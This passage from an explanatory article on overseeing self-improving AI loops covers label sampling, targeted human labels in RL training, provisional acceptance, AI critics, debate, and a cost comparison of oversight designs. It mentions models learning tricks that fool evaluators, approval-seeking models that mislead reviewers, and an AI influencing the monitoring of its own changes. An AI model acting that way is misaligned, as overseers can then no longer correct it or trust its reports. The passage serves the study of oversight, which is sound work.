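People have to choose the sample at random, or at least with known probabilities. If they check every doubtful output and one in 50 of the confident ones, each confident output they check has to count 50 times, or the estimate will mostly describe the doubtful outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, though some recent ones let people use earlier labels to choose what to label next. The correction also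 treats people's verdicts as the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any judge error rates, but this doesn't help if the human labels share the judge's mistakes.

Sampling also leaves nearly all the bad outputs in the batch. A team can use a sample to estimate that 30% of a batch is bad, but not to identify all the bad outputs, so sampling suits decisions about the whole batch, such as whether to keep a training run.

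### Choosing which labels to buy for training

Training can use human labels directly. In majority-vote training, as described earlier, the model's most common answer serves as the label, and long runs collapse. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, replaced the majority answer with the true one for 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing that 20%. They trained three Qwen3 models on a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

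| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for 20%, chosen by their method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. The paper's method kept training stable and, for the 8B model, scored within a point of training with every label.

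Choosing which problems humans label works because some labels change the training update much more than others. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times, with six attempts agreeing on the same wrong answer and three correct. Majority voting rewards the six and penalizes the three, which is nearly the opposite of what it should do. If none of the ten is correct, majority voting still rewards the six, while the true label rewards none. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value by the distance between the training scores from the majority label and those from the true label. That distance is about 6.0 for the problem with three correct attempts and 3.2 for the one with none. If the majority is right, the distance is zero and a human label changes nothing.

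Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so the method trains two small classifiers to predict the distance from signals such as response length and how the answers are distributed. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right. Problems whose majority answer it rates most reliable keep that answer as their label, with less weight when the classifier is less sure. The second predicts how misleading the majority answer would be as a label for each remaining problem. People label the problems where it would be most misleading, and the others are left out of training.

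Some of the improvement came from leaving problems out. The random method kept the majority answer for every unlabelled problem, and it did better when Wang and colleagues dropped those problems and trained only on the labelled 20%. Choosing which problems to label by the true distance, while keeping the majority answers for the rest, gave 39.5% for the 8B model and didn't help the 1.7B model. Targeting also contributed, since performance fell when they kept the rest of the method but chose the problems to label at random from the unreliable ones. The experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, and a separate test used logic puzzles. The classifiers would have less to learn from on tasks where people disagree about the answer.

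*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) needed far fewer labels. It bases the reward on an evaluator's reply to the question "Is the answer correct?" In long runs, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable. Showing it for only 1% still prevented the late collapse, but with a slight loss of accuracy.

The 1% probably worked there, while a random 20% failed for Wang and colleagues, because the mistakes were of different kinds. If a model learns one trick that fools the evaluator on every question, a few random checks will penalize the trick wherever it appears. A wrong majority answer is specific to one problem, so a label for another problem does little to correct it. But a trick that is rewarded often enough can survive occasional checks. Some runs by Egashira and colleagues collapsed even with an accurate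 verifier on every tenth step. So a team can't choose a safe share of labels without knowing what kind of error its verifier makes.

### Accepting changes provisionally

People sometimes don't need to judge a change in advance, because its effects will show whether it was good. The loop can apply the change, monitor the results and undo it if they are bad. Of the fifty published loops that Macedo classified, only three relied mainly on evidence from a change's effects.

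The change in the earlier example has a 0.8 probability of being good. Suppose that if it is bad, its harm of 3 builds up evenly over its lifetime. If the team notices every bad change after a tenth of that time, and undoing it adds 0.2 to the harm, the total harm from a bad change is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 instead of 3.

| What the loop does with the change | Average value |
|---|---|
| Accepts it for good, unread | 0.20 |
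| Waits for a perfect review that costs 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Accepts it provisionally and notices every bad change early | 0.70 |
| Accepts it provisionally and never notices half of the bad changes | 0.45 |

Provisional acceptance works better than review here if the team notices most of the bad changes, but the advantage disappears if half of the harm goes unnoticed. Provisional acceptance also lets good changes help immediately, whereas in the earlier queue example a change could wait 125 days.

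The closest thing to a controlled test is Park and Choi's signup page experiment, where deciding by measured signups worked better than relying on an AI judge. The signups were simulated, though, and the results were immediate and noise-free, so the experiment shows the benefit of deciding by results without the difficulty of waiting for them.

Waiting is a problem when changes build on one another. If a loop makes ten changes a day and results take two weeks, 140 newer changes are in place by the time the results for a bad one arrive. If 5% of them depend on the bad change, undoing it means reworking those seven, and perhaps others that depend on them. The cause may also be unclear, since all 140 could have affected the same measurement. Releasing changes to separate random groups of users isolates the effect of each change but needs many users.

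Wrong decisions are even harder to undo in training. As Huang and colleagues point out, a wrong decision affects later rounds, because each policy the loop keeps collects the data for the next one. Deleting a bad training example later doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The team can restore an older version of the model, but then it also loses any later improvements.

Other changes are unsuitable for provisional acceptance because their harm appears late or rarely. A fault that affects one use in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000 uses. A security hole may cause no harm for a year and then a great deal within hours. Some harm can't be undone, such as leaked personal data, a deleted archive or a sent message. Changes to the monitoring itself should never be accepted provisionally, because they may hide the results that would lead somebody to reverse them.

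### Critics that help a person find faults

The designs so far reduce how often people make decisions, but each decision is still only as good as the person's ability to judge the work. A person who can't find the bug in a long program may still be able to confirm it once somebody points to the line. AI critics are meant to help by pointing out possible errors for people to check.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone, including flaws that the researchers had asked human writers to hide. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for code. On programs with naturally occurring errors, the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and people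 comparing the critiques preferred the critic's 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which can lead a person to reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to filter out its false alarms.

How much a critic helps depends on how the reviewer uses it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 40% of serious faults. A critic finds 60%, and the reviewer recognizes nine out of ten of those as real. If the reviewer only checks the critic's list, they find 54%. If the reviewer also keeps searching as carefully as before, and the two find faults independently, together they find 1 − 0.6 × 0.46 = 72%. If the critic finds only 20%, a reviewer who relies on it finds 18%, less than half of what the same person would have found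 alone.

Something like this may have happened in Dong and colleagues' study, where experts missed more than half of the errors planted in an AI judge's scores. But some of those errors may simply have been hard to spot.

### Debate between two AI systems

A critic can make mistakes that its user can't detect. Debate tries to guard against this by having a second system argue the other side, so that the system that benefits from exposing a false claim can do so.

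Most debate experiments use questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), one person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations from the story. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

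Earlier results were much less encouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who read arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments, did no better than people who read no arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges in place of people. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

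That last finding is a problem for self-improving loops, because a reviewer of a code change usually has all the code but has difficulty understanding it, and debate has the least support in that situation. A debater also can't quote evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as how visitors will respond to a new page.

Debate still has one advantage over a single adviser that matters more as models get stronger. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with less skilled AI ones. As skill increased, judges of debates became more accurate, but judges who heard only one adviser became less accurate, because a skilled adviser is more convincing when wrong. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in training, where evaluators misjudged more programs from a model that had learned to win approval. Training a loop's critic on whether people accept its advice also rewards it for winning approval.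 One way to reward accuracy instead is to add a second verifier, as Shao and colleagues did, to check whether each reported flaw is real.

These experiments with people used models from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are better at finding faults and probably also better at persuading, so it's hard to guess whether the results would be better or worse with them.

### The same thousand changes under each design

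This comparison of the designs uses a hypothetical batch of 1,000 changes, 200 of them bad. A review takes ten minutes, and reviewers approve every good change but miss 30% of the bad ones. Under escalation, a judge accepts 600 changes with confidence, 60 of them bad, and people review the other 400. Under sampling, people review 100 changes. Under provisional acceptance, monitoring flags half of the bad changes and 50 good ones, and people review those. With assistance, reviewers take 12 minutes per change and miss only 15% of the bad ones.

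| Design | Human time | Bad changes that stay | If the AI is wrong or deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 167 hours | 60 | No AI judge to rely on |
| Escalation | 67 hours | 102 | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
| Sampling | 17 hours | 186 | The estimate becomes less precise but not biased |
| Provisional acceptance | 25 hours | 130 | Little effect, unless it can influence the monitoring |
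| Assistance | 200 hours | 30 | It can talk reviewers into mistakes |

All the inputs are invented, and different ones would change the results. For example, if the judge were right 99% of the time when confident, escalation would still take 67 hours but would let through about 64 bad changes, almost as few as reading everything. The table also leaves out the calibration labels that escalation needs and the harm that all 200 bad changes do under provisional acceptance before anyone notices them.

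Sampling saves the most time, but it removes almost none of the bad changes, and reviewers' mistakes affect its estimate. Reviewers would find 14 bad changes among the 100 and estimate that 14% of the batch is bad, when the true figure is 20%. Assistance takes extra time, so it makes most sense for decisions that affect many other decisions, such as approving a rubric or labelling a calibration set, where a few better judgements are worth many extra hours.

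Because the designs fail in different ways, a team can use one to check another. For example, a team that relies on escalation could have someone thoroughly examine a random 30 of the 600 changes that the judge accepted. This would take five hours at ten minutes each. The team could stop the loop if seven or more were bad. If 10% of the accepted changes are still bad, as when the team set the threshold, this rule would cause a false alarm about 3% of the time. If training has raised the share to 30%, the rule would catch the increase 84% of the time.
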